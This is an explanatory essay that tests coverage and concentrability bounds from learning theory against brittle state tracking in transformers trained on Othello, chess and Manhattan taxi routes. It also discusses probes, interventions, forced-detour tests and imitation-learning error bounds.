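# Whether coverage theory explains brittle world representations in sequence-prediction models

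## Sequence models that track a board or a map, and how they fail

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a list of symbols, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The language models behind chatbots work this way, with fragments of words as their tokens. Researchers have also trained much smaller sequence models on the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi ride. These settings are useful because their rules are exact, so a short program can check every prediction. The networks receive only the moves, not the board or the map, but many still build an internal record of the current position. That record, or the network's use of it, can fail on unusual inputs. One candidate explanation is poor coverage, meaning that the training data contain too few inputs of the kind on which the model later fails.

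The network is trained to predict the next token. It reads the opening part of a training sequence, the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this at every position of every sequence. The procedure never uses the rules, so the probability of an illegal move falls only because that move is never the right answer in the training data.

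All the models below are transformers. A transformer passes the prefix through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, at every token position.

### Three set-ups

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Each token names one of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, and the model predicts the next square from those played so far. The true state after a prefix is the content of all 64 squares (empty, black or white) and whose turn it is. The transcript does not show the colours directly, since a single move can flip discs all over the board.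 One version of the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. The legal-move error, the share of top predictions that were illegal in the true state, was 0.01% for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Chess has a richer state: the square of every piece, the side to move, and a few rights, such as castling, that depend on earlier moves. The move list determines all of this exactly, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, relies on that. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) writes each move as two tokens, the starting square and the ending square, so a prompt that stops after a starting square tests whether the model predicts a square that the piece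 there can reach. In one example the prompt ends in f1, where White has a bishop. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model is not tracking the type of piece on f1, because bishops do not move sideways. A prediction of g2 would suggest that it is not tracking White's own pawn on that square. After training on 200,000 games, the model named a legal ending square 97.7% of the time when the prompt gave the piece that moved in the real game, and 91.9% when it gave another movable piece.

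Balogh and Jelasity later trained 24 chess models with the same notation, using six datasets and four training objectives (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, 2026). The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games.

The third set-up replaces the board with a street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned Manhattan taxi journeys into sequences that list an origin, a destination, one compass direction per street and an end token. The model reads the sequence so far and predicts the next turn. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state is the pair of current intersection and destination, giving about 21 million possible states. A turn is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction. They trained models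 on shortest paths, perturbed shortest paths and random walks; the random-walk data contained 91 million rides. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, call these models TaxiGPT and focus on the random-walk version, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

In all of these set-ups, many different prefixes lead to the same state, and the legal continuations depend only on that state. A model that encoded the state correctly and based its predictions on it would get the rules right after all of those prefixes, including prefixes unlike any in its training data.

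### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers. To find out whether they encode the state, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that guesses the state from the activations. Li and colleagues ran games through the trained Othello-GPT and trained a probe to predict the true content of each square from the activations after each move. Their best probe, a two-layer network, misread 1.7% of squares in held-out data. The same kind of probe misread about 26% when trained on a network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the board by itself.

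A simpler linear probe had error rates above 20% in every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced these errors to the labels. When they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, because a different probe might find it.

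A probe that succeeds leaves a different gap. The researcher adds it from outside, and no layer of the network receives its output. Activations may carry the position as a by-product of some other computation, much as tyre tread reveals a car's mileage although the engine does not depend on it. Some of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models make the point vividly. In half of them the training objective included a board probe on the last layer, so that training rewarded a readable board as well as good move predictions. With ten million random games, one such model reached a probe accuracy of 100.00% on test games. Yet an opponent that played only legal moves, and chose them to provoke a mistake, still forced an invalid output in 97.6% of games, against 97.2% for the same model without the extra objective. (Many of these outputs declared the game over too early. Illegal moves alone account for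 45.2% and 44.5% of games.)

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the board reading itself broke down under attack by using a second opponent, which picks the legal moves that most disrupt the probe's reading. Of the illegal moves this opponent drew from the jointly trained model, only 5.1% were legal on the board as the probe read it. In the other cases, the model predicted a move that the probe's reading ruled out. This evidence is limited because the probes look only at the last layer. A network could compute a board in an earlier layer, use it there, and carry a leftover copy to the last layer.

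An intervention tests more directly whether a network uses its representation of the state. The researcher edits the activations to encode a different state, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the predictions change to match. Li and colleagues altered one square at a time and compared the model's top predictions with the moves legal on the altered board, counting omissions and false inclusions. The mean was 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the mean after the edit was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 on their version of the test by adding a single vector at each layer. These results are good evidence for a world representation in the full sense, meaning activity that encodes the state and that the network can use to predict. However, Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language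 Models*, note in their survey of the Othello work that shallow models fail to use the board representation causally.

A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the network always relies on the state. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect the network uses a shortcut that works when few squares remain empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in those endgames, with 0.112 errors per case, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut at once.

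### From a legal detour to an illegal turn

A model can score well on average and still be breakable, as the random-walk TaxiGPT shows. It is excellent by the usual measures. Its top prediction on test rides is almost always legal, and a linear probe recovers the current intersection in 99% of cases. When Vafa and colleagues gave it unseen pairs of origin and destination and let it choose every turn, 99% of its rides were valid.

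They then introduced detours. At each step, with 75% probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, while ensuring that a route to the destination within 100 moves remained. Every street on such a ride exists, so the prefix stays legal and the taxi always has a definite position. But the prefix becomes unusual, because the model's probabilities reflect the frequencies in its training rides, and those rides almost never contain a long chain of its lowest-ranked turns. Beckmann and colleagues observed that the lowest-ranked turn also tends to point away from the destination, so the ride grows long without making progress. They count a taxi as being in unfamiliar territory when it has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, which is true of 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides.

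A ride fails when the model, after forced detours, is left to choose a turn itself and picks a direction in which no street runs. With detours forced at half the steps, 93% of rides were still valid, compared with 51% at three quarters of the steps. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test with a slightly different stopping rule and found an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides, which they attribute to a weakened internal signal for the taxi's position.

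### Three possible faults

The illegal turn by itself does not reveal what went wrong, and there are at least three possibilities.

A model may score highly without representing the state at all, as Vafa and colleagues show with an invented game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is legal if its column is not yet full. A model that ignores the prefix and gives every column a probability of one seventh represents nothing about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states. It performs badly only when columns fill up.

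A network can also represent the state but update it wrongly. In Othello, a single missed flip leaves a disc with the wrong colour, and a network that applies the rules perfectly to that faulty board will still produce illegal moves. Transformers compute their representation of the state afresh at each token position, in a fixed number of layers and with access to what they computed at earlier positions, rather than amending one stored board. A wrong update therefore means that the representation at the latest position does not match the true state, although the network encodes other states correctly.

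Finally, the record may be correct, but the network may use it wrongly or not at all. This seems to have happened in the chess models that predicted moves that were illegal on the board recovered by the probe, though the doubt about the last layer applies here too.

Any of the three failures could explain the bishop error in Toshniwal and colleagues' model. When the network predicts g1, it may have no record of what stands on f1, its record may have come to show a rook there, or it may correctly record a bishop while the later layers favour g1 anyway. Probes and interventions together can narrow this down. If a probe reads the state well on ordinary prefixes but badly on the one that fails, that suggests a faulty update. If the probe reads the state correctly at the moment of failure, and interventions have established that the network normally uses that representation, the fault is more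 likely to be in how the network uses it. A missing state is the hardest to establish, because a better probe might still find it.

### The coverage explanation and what it has to answer

The coverage explanation relies on the distribution of training examples rather than on any of this machinery. A network makes small errors where examples are plentiful. Where they are scarce, large errors add almost nothing to the training loss, so training does little to remove them. These errors barely affect results on a test that draws inputs in the same proportions as the training data, but results can get worse the more a test favours inputs that were scarce in training. On this view, the detours led the taxi model to inputs on which it was already unreliable. The explanation still has to specify what the training data should cover. For example, when a bizarre route ends at a familiar intersection,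 the training data cover the state well but hardly cover the prefix at all.

An explanation of the failures, this one or a rival, should answer four questions.

If coverage explains the failures, they should be concentrated on inputs that were rare in training, as they are on the detour rides. Frequent errors on inputs that were common in training would count against this explanation. Correct predictions on inputs that never appeared in training would show that something besides coverage affects the model's predictions.

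A useful account should predict how much error a given shortage of data produces, and whether that error is counted per step or per sequence, because the claim that rare inputs are risky fits almost any result. Balogh and Jelasity's standard model, trained on 16 million human games, plays 99.85% legal moves. If its errors were independent, about one in ten 70-move games would contain at least one illegal move. This is a rough estimate that no source reports, and the figure would be lower if errors clustered. The taxi model's error rate is also much lower per turn than per ride. Beckmann and colleagues report that 99% of its turns are legal, but when it generated rides between distant points, 8.5% of them included an illegal turn.

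Coverage cannot explain why models trained on the same rides perform differently on the same fixed test, because it depends only on the training and test inputs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra layers improved taxi models substantially, while extra width had almost no effect. The comparison is less clear when the test follows the turn each network ranks lowest, because that turn varies and the networks end up on different streets.

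If the failures come from a shortage of data, adding data of the missing kind should remove them, and Balogh and Jelasity did find that larger datasets made their chess models harder to break. If a deeper network or a different training objective removed the failures without any change to the data, that would mean the old data was already sufficient for a better model. Results from correcting the activations during a ride are harder to interpret. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection gives the network the position information it was missing, so a legal turn afterwards shows that the later layers can use a good position signal, but doesn't explain why the network failed to produce one.

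## What coverage bounds prove

A coverage bound limits how much worse a trained model can do under covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Board games and street maps meet this condition if the "answer" is the set of legal moves. In Othello, the same moves are legal after a given prefix whether random players or champions produced it. But champions and random players choose differently in the same position, so if the model were scored on predicting the actual next move, the answers would change along with the inputs. The bounds here therefore apply to legal-move error rather than the next-move prediction loss used in training.

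### The basic bound

Let p(x) be the probability of a prefix x under the training distribution and q(x) its probability under the test distribution. The density ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so a ratio of 20 means that the prefix turns up twenty times as often in the test as in training. Let C be the largest ratio over all prefixes. Let e(x) be 1 if the model's top prediction after x is illegal and 0 if it is legal. The bound takes two lines:

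test error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) e(x)

≤ C × Σ p(x) e(x) = C × training-distribution error

The first line multiplies and divides by p(x), which is called a change of measure. The second replaces every ratio with the largest one, which cannot lower the sum because no term is negative. "Training-distribution error" means error on new sequences from the source of the training data. Researchers estimate this error from held-out sequences because a model may do better on the ones it trained on.

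The derivation uses no fact about neural networks, so the limit holds for a transformer, a lookup table or a model that guesses at random. No experiment can refute it. If a measured test error exceeded the limit, either someone mismeasured one of the quantities or the correct answers changed between training and test. Experiments can only measure how close a particular model comes to the limit.

That distance can be large. Suppose one region, such as long detours, holds 1% of training inputs and 20% of test inputs, and the relative frequencies of inputs within the region, and of those outside it, stay the same. The density ratio is 20 inside the region and about 0.81 outside it, so C is 20. If the training-distribution error is 0.1%, the bound limits the test error to 2%.

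A model reaches that limit if all its errors lie in the region. The region contains 1% of training inputs, so a model that fails on 0.1% of all training inputs fails on a tenth of the region. Since the region contains 20% of test inputs, the test error is 2%. If the errors are spread evenly across all inputs, the test error stays at 0.1%. If they all lie outside the region, it falls slightly, to 0.08%.

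These three models have the same training-distribution error and face the same shift, so the bound is the same for all three. The coverage explanation also requires the model's errors to be concentrated where training data were scarce. This is a claim about how networks learn, and it doesn't follow from the inequality.

### A milder measure of the shift

The largest ratio can depend on a few unusual inputs. If 0.1% of the test inputs in the example instead came from a small region that holds one in a million training inputs, the ratio in that region would be 1,000, and the basic bound would rise from 2% to 100%. But the region can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the test error, because it holds only 0.1% of the test inputs.

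A milder bound averages the squared ratio over the training distribution. This average equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence, the sum of (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x) over all inputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the first line of the derivation above, gives

test error ≤ √((1 + χ²) × training-distribution error)

In the original example, 1 + χ² is about 4.6, and adding the pocket raises it only to about 5.6. The new bound rises from 6.8% to 7.5%, while the basic bound rises from 2% to 100%. Without the pocket, the basic bound is tighter because the new bound takes a square root, which turns a training-distribution error of 0.1% into 3.2% before accounting for the shift.

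With full knowledge of the ratios, one can do better than either formula. An error counts at most once per input, so the worst possible model fails on the inputs with the highest ratio first and works downwards until it has used up its 0.1%. With the pocket included, that model has a test error of 2.1%. (No source reports these figures. They assume a constant ratio within each region.)

The squared ratio and the maximum belong to one family, which *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2023) extends to arbitrary powers. Higher powers give more weight to rare extremes and weaken the training-distribution error less, and in the limit they give the basic bound. The mean squared ratio never exceeds the maximum. The paper's background section reverses this inequality, but a later lemma states it correctly.

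So far the model's training-distribution error has been measured, but learning theory can also predict it from the amount of data. Suppose the learner picks from a finite class of functions that contains the correct one, an assumption called realizability. With n independent examples, standard results put the error at roughly the logarithm of the class size, divided by n. Multiplying by C gives a limit on test error, so a tenfold increase in C takes ten times as much data to offset. Both the class and realizability matter much more when a learner has to make a series of decisions.

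### When the policy chooses the inputs

In a game or a taxi ride, whoever picks the moves also determines which inputs come next. Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect rewards by acting, has a developed theory of this situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, without trying any actions itself.

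Each policy produces its own distribution over state-action pairs. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio of a policy's density to the data's density at any such pair. Theorists use two main forms of it, which differ in how many policies the data must cover.

The demanding form takes the maximum over all policies. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition to Munos (2003). Their version requires that no distribution a policy could produce, after any number of steps, exceed the data distribution by more than a factor of C at any state and action.

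Under that condition they prove a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. It begins with an arbitrary guess. For each recorded step, it adds the reward to the discounted value that the current guess assigns to the best action in the next state. It then fits a new function to these targets and repeats. To bring the resulting policy within a fraction α of the largest possible value, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to

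C × ln(|F|/δ) / (α² (1 − γ)⁴)

Here |F| is the size of the function class, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The amount of data required is proportional to C. Munos and Szepesvári proved a related guarantee in 2008. Chen and Jiang note that it covers infinite function classes, but its error shrinks more slowly, with the fourth root of the sample size instead of the square root. *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning* (Kausthubh and Bharadwaj, 2025) still uses the coefficient as a multiplier in its bounds for learning several tasks at once.

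Chen and Jiang's guarantee also requires both realizability and completeness. Completeness means that the class can represent the updated version of every function it contains, which is needed because each round of the algorithm fits a new target built from the previous guess. This condition is awkward in practice because adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, though it can never destroy realizability. Each added function brings a new target that the class must also represent.

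Completeness matters less for sequence-prediction networks. Chen and Jiang show that if a learner chooses among full models of the environment, only one of them needs to be correct. Next-move prediction is simpler still, because the data contain the move to predict and the network never has to fit a target made from its own earlier predictions. The part of the theory about coverage applies to these networks more readily than the part about value functions.

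Covering all policies is a strong requirement. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines, where the data mostly contain pulls of the better one. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 pulls are of the better machine. A policy that always plays the worse machine then has a density ratio of 1,000, so C is 1,000, even though the good policy is easy to find from these data. In longer problems, such irrelevant policies can make C grow exponentially with the number of steps.

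### Covering a single policy

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) requires coverage only of the policy the learner wants to match, usually the best one. Its coefficient, C*, compares how often that policy takes each action in each state with how often the same pair appears in the data, and is the largest of these ratios. C* equals 1 when all the data come from an expert who follows the best policy, and is about 1.001 in the slot-machine example.

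Under this weaker condition, the learner must be more careful. Suppose the best machine always pays 0.5, and each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. If a bad machine appears in the data only once and paid 1, its average payout is 1, and a learner that picks the highest average will choose it. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that such mistakes can still substantially reduce the learner's expected payout at any sample size of 500 or more, even when over 90% of the data are pulls of the best machine. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer observations.

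For a single choice among machines, the pessimistic learner's expected loss is at most of order √(C*/N), where N is the number of samples and logarithmic factors are ignored. For problems with many steps and S states, the bound is of order √(S C*/N) times a factor that depends on the discount. When nearly all the data come from an expert, the loss shrinks faster, at a rate of order S/N. The algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, so the guarantee requires no assumption about a function class, but the bound includes the factor S as a result.

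Pessimism works because the learner can stay where the data are dense. The guarantee for a pessimistic learner therefore has little bearing on a test that forces TaxiGPT to take its lowest-ranked turns, because the test removes that option and ordinary next-move training includes no penalty for sparse data.

The single-policy ratio is still useful for assessing a finished model. If one policy generates all the test moves, the change-of-measure argument requires only the ratio for that policy. Even the detour procedure counts as one policy after training, because the network's fixed ranking determines which turns the procedure forces. Before training, that ranking is unknown, so a guarantee would have to cover every policy the detours might follow, which requires the demanding form of concentrability. The same applies to an opponent who picks moves to provoke an error.

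### Whether good coverage is possible at all

In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) define coverability as the smallest all-policy concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve in an environment. It measures how hard the environment is to cover, regardless of what data exist. They prove that when coverability is low and completeness holds, an agent that explores for itself can learn efficiently without knowing the ideal data distribution. Good coverage of a single policy isn't enough for this result.

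An equivalent formula, which Liu and colleagues take from the same work, makes coverability easy to compute in simple cases. Each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy could reach it at a given step. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, for each pair reachable at a given step, some policy reaches it with certainty, so coverability is the largest number of pairs reachable at any one step.

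The formula gives very different answers for states and prefixes on the Manhattan map. This calculation is not in any source, and it assumes a fixed origin and destination and counts each of the map's 9,846 streets as one legal turn from one intersection. If the inputs are states, coverability is at most 9,846, and data spread evenly over the streets would give a ratio no higher than that. If the inputs are prefixes, every route counts separately. With only two legal turns at each intersection, there are 2⁶⁰ routes of 60 turns, or about a billion billion, and no realistic dataset could cover them all.

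The smaller number applies only if the model's predictions depend on the state alone. If they also depend on the route to that state, the ratio over prefixes applies instead.

Xie and colleagues show that if a small set of hidden states generates an enormous number of possible observations, such as the screens of an Atari game, coverability depends on the number of hidden states. Their result assumes that the hidden state alone determines how likely each observation is. It doesn't close the gap described above, because this assumption fails when the board is the hidden state and the prefix is the observation. A player can choose among many move orders that lead to the same board, so the probability of a prefix also depends on the policy.

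### How errors compound

The theory comes closest to next-move prediction in imitation learning. In behaviour cloning, the learner trains to predict an expert's actions. During training it sees only situations the expert reached, but when it acts alone, a mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound in this way and derived a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps, T.

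The reason is a short sum. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's path. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it is then wrong at every step from t onwards, which is T − t + 1 mistakes. Adding over all steps gives at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

For 60 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this limit is 1.83 mistakes on average, compared with 0.06 if mistakes had no after-effects. The general theorem allows the error rate to vary between steps. If the errors all occur at the first step, each one can spoil the whole sequence, and the limit rises to εT².

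Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which growth of this order occurs. The learner trains to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it predicts from its own previous output. The published formula matches a two-valued sequence in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. With the same 60 steps and 0.1% error rate, the formula gives about 1.76 mistakes.

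The compounding bound needs no density ratio because it assumes total failure once the learner leaves the expert's path. In effect, it treats every state off that path as uncovered. A learner that remains fairly accurate after a mistake will do much better than the bound.

Ross and colleagues also prove a milder result for a learner whose error rate is ε on the states it reaches itself. Its extra cost over the expert is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action could add if the expert took over afterwards. If the cost is the number of wrong actions, u is at most 1 and the bound grows linearly with T. Their training method, DAgger, aims to produce such a learner. The current learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the next learner trains on all the data collected. For legal moves, such labels would be easy to produce, because a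 program can list the legal moves after any legal prefix.

### What log loss changes

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) questions whether quadratic growth fairly describes modern practice. The usual argument first bounds the learner's error rate per step at order log|Π|/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. It then multiplies that rate by up to T² to bound performance over a whole sequence. Each part is tight on its own, but the combination can be too pessimistic for a learner that minimises log loss, which is the loss used to train language models and all the networks in the previous section.

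Log loss summed over a sequence equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete sequences. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that the probability of any disagreement between learner and expert along an entire sequence is of order log|Π|/n, regardless of the sequence's length. The older argument established that rate only for an average single step, so its bound for a sequence of T steps was T times larger.

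Their proof also avoids switching from the expert's states to the learner's. Until they first disagree, the expert and learner follow the same path, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is acting. If the loss at each of T steps is at most 1, the total loss is of order T log|Π|/n, which is linear in T.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose T² bound still holds for a given error rate per step. The newer result concerns how low log-loss training can push the errors with a given number of sequences. It requires realizability and a log|Π| that does not grow with T. The second condition is reasonable when the same weights handle every step, as in a transformer. If each step had its own parameters, log|Π| would grow with T and the quadratic rate would return. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that performance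 relative to the expert did not get worse as sequences got longer. Their tests on text generation with transformers gave similar but less clear results.

When the expert acts at random and every step carries its own reward, the loss is of order T√(log|Π|/n), so the number of sequences needed to keep it constant grows with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this in general. The players in Othello-GPT's random games and the drivers in TaxiGPT's random walks are experts who act at random.

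### From one move to a whole game

The basic bound applies to one-step legality, where the test supplies every prefix. Errors don't compound, because the model's prediction never becomes part of its next input. If the model makes a prediction after every prefix in games of T moves that someone else played, its expected number of illegal predictions per game is at most T × C × training-distribution error. Here C compares all the prefixes in the test games with all those in the training games. Expected counts add up even if errors cluster, so the bound grows linearly with T.

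The same product is also an upper bound on the chance of at least one illegal prediction in a game, but it soon becomes too large to be useful. At the 2% from the earlier example, the product for a 60-move game is 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

If the model plays the entire game itself, the imitation results apply, and legality turns out to be an easy case. The difficulty with random experts lies in matching how often they choose each action. Legality only requires the model to avoid moves that the expert never makes. Foster and colleagues measure the gap between the model's distribution over whole sequences and the expert's with the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all sequences of (√P̂ − √P*)², where P̂ is the model's probability and P* the expert's. Every sequence that contains an illegal move has P* = 0 and so contributes exactly P̂ to the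 sum. Adding up those terms alone gives

chance that the model's game contains an illegal move ≤ squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

The second inequality is Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss, which also holds for random experts. The first is a short consequence that they don't state. Together, the two inequalities limit the illegal moves in a whole game without a factor for the game's length. The assumptions are independent and entirely legal training games, realizability, an exact minimum of the training loss, and a model that samples moves from its own probabilities.

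For real networks, the bound is far too large to be informative. TaxiGPT has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million rides. If each parameter takes 16 bits, counting every possible setting of the weights makes log|Π| about 17 billion. The bound on the chance of an invalid ride is then more than 360, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would take over three trillion rides. In Vafa and colleagues' test of undisturbed driving, the trained model produced valid rides 99% of the time, so the theory does not account for most of what made learning possible here. No source makes this calculation of the bound either.

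Forced detours and hostile opponents fall between these cases, since the model makes some of the moves and an outsider makes the rest. The guarantee for self-generated games does not apply directly. A change of measure can still connect the disturbed rides to the undisturbed ones, but the density ratio for a whole ride is the product of the ratios at each turn. If the model takes a turn with probability 10% and the test forces it 75% of the time, that turn multiplies the ratio by at least 7.5. Ten such turns multiply it by more than 500 million.

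## What the bounds leave undecided for a sequence model

Ten forced turns can raise the density ratio of a taxi ride above 500 million, which makes the basic bound too loose to rule anything out. Yet the ride may end at an intersection that training rides cross frequently. Whether the training data cover such a ride depends on whether one measures coverage over prefixes or states, and the theorems don't determine which to use.

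### Prefixes and states

A sequence model's actual input is the prefix, and the density ratio of a prefix is the product of the ratios for each move. If every legal move were equally likely in Othello-GPT's random training games, and every position offered five, then a test that always plays one particular game would have a ratio of 5 after one move, about 3,000 after five and about 95 trillion after twenty.

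Ratios over states can stay much smaller. Let P(s) and Q(s) be the probabilities of state s in training and in the test, and let p(x|s) and q(x|s) be the shares of visits to s that arrive by the prefix x. The density ratio of a prefix then splits into two factors:

w(x) = Q(s)/P(s) × q(x|s)/p(x|s)

Q(s)/P(s) is the state ratio. The other factor, the route ratio, compares how often this route to the state occurs in testing and in training. The state ratio equals the average of w(x) over all prefixes that lead to s, weighted by their frequency in training, so it can never exceed the largest prefix ratio. It can be far smaller than that, because ten strange turns may increase the route ratio enormously while leaving the state ratio near 1.

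Using the smaller number means getting the route ratio out of the derivation. Suppose the network's error is the same after every prefix that leads to a given state, and call it e(s). Grouping the prefixes by state gives

test error = Σ Q(s) e(s) ≤ (largest state ratio) × Σ P(s) e(s)

and the last sum is the training-distribution error.

The grouping fails if the error differs between routes to the same state. For example, an intersection might account for 1% of inputs in both training and the test, so its state ratio is 1. Suppose 0.1% of arrivals there follow a long detour in training, but 50% do in the test. If a network errs after every detour and never otherwise, its error rate at this intersection is 0.1% in training and 50% in the test, whereas a bound based on the state ratio would limit the test rate to 0.1%.

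The assumption requires the network to be consistent, which is less than being correct. A network that predicts a nonexistent street north of some intersection satisfies it, provided it makes the same mistake however the taxi got there. But this consistency is a large part of what a world representation should provide. A bound based on states therefore assumes that the network already treats prefixes alike when they lead to the same state. It cannot explain why a network handles a position well after one prefix and badly after another, because its own assumption excludes that case. (The bound would also hold if the test reached each state by the same mix of prefixes as the training data, but detours change that mix by design.)

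The taxi model's training data probably includes enough rides through each intersection. Whether a turn is legal depends only on the current intersection, and the 91 million rides average nearly 20,000 for each of the 4,580 intersections, even if each ride is counted at only one. No source reports this average, and the rides may be spread unevenly. Still, if error depended only on the intersection, detours could increase it only by sending the taxi to intersections that the model also handles badly on ordinary rides. Comparing the error at each intersection after ordinary and detoured arrivals would test whether error depends only on the intersection.

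Counting the prefixes missing from training, by contrast, would predict too many errors. If each position had five legal moves, 20 million training games would contain at most about one in five million of the possible twenty-move openings. The first twenty moves of nearly every new random game would then match no training game, yet Othello-GPT's legal-move error on such games was 0.01%. A missing prefix is therefore not enough to cause an error. This result is consistent with the basic bound, because the training and test games come from the same source and the density ratio is 1.

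A more useful measure would distinguish prefixes only where the network does. Suppose the network condenses each prefix into a summary, and its error depends on the prefix only through that summary. The bound can then use the ratio between summaries instead of the ratio between prefixes. The last layer's activations are always such a summary, because the network computes its prediction from them alone. A coarser summary might combine the taxi's position with the length of the ride so far and the distance still to go.

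Beckmann and colleagues' category of unfamiliar territory, long rides that are still far from their destination, would be one region of such a summary. It contains 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides. If it contained 20% of the inputs in a detour test, a figure invented for illustration, its ratio would be 200. That is a serious shift even at a familiar intersection, though far below 500 million. Researchers can find out which summary a network uses only by studying the network after training, so a version of coverage that depends on the summary is hard to use as a forecast.

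### A straight line beyond its data

A small density ratio is enough to keep the test error low, but it isn't necessary. Suppose measurements follow a straight line plus random noise with variance 1. Someone fits a line by least squares to n measurements at x values spread evenly between 0 and 1, then uses it to predict between 2 and 3. No training input falls in the test interval, so the density ratio is infinite and the basic bound gives no limit. Yet the mean squared error of the fitted line is about 50/n on the test interval, compared with 2/n on the training interval. With 5,000 measurements, the error on the test interval is about 0.01.

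The line transfers because it has only two unknowns, its height and its slope, and the training data determine both. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable, which is the same as minimising log loss. With enough data, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, they show that the extra loss on the test distribution is at most of order

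Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training (source) and test (target) distributions. A Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_S measures how imprecisely the training data determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much that imprecision affects the test loss. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the straight line, the trace of I_S⁻¹I_T is 2 without a shift and 50 with it. If the test interval ran from 10 to 11, the trace would be 1,202. Predicting further away requires more data for the same accuracy, but the error still shrinks as n grows.

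One of the paper's examples shows how far this measure can depart from the density ratio. The training inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the output is a linear function of them plus noise, and the test moves the mean of the inputs by a distance r. If their spread stays the same, the trace is d + r². With ten dimensions and a shift of 3, it rises from 10 to 19, so the learner needs about twice as much data. The largest density ratio is infinite, and the average squared ratio, which the milder bound uses, is about 8,100. (These figures apply the paper's formula and a standard result for normal distributions.)

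Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor for all true parameter values in a small region. Their result requires the model to be well specified, that is, realizable.

If the measurements in the straight-line example follow the curve y = x², the best line on the interval from 0 to 1 is y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 there. At x = 3, however, the line gives about 2.8 and the curve gives 9, and more measurements between 0 and 1 will not help. Ge and colleagues confirm that maximum likelihood can give the wrong parameters when the model family is misspecified. Weighting each training example by its density ratio can fix this in some cases, but their guarantee for that method requires the ratio to be bounded.

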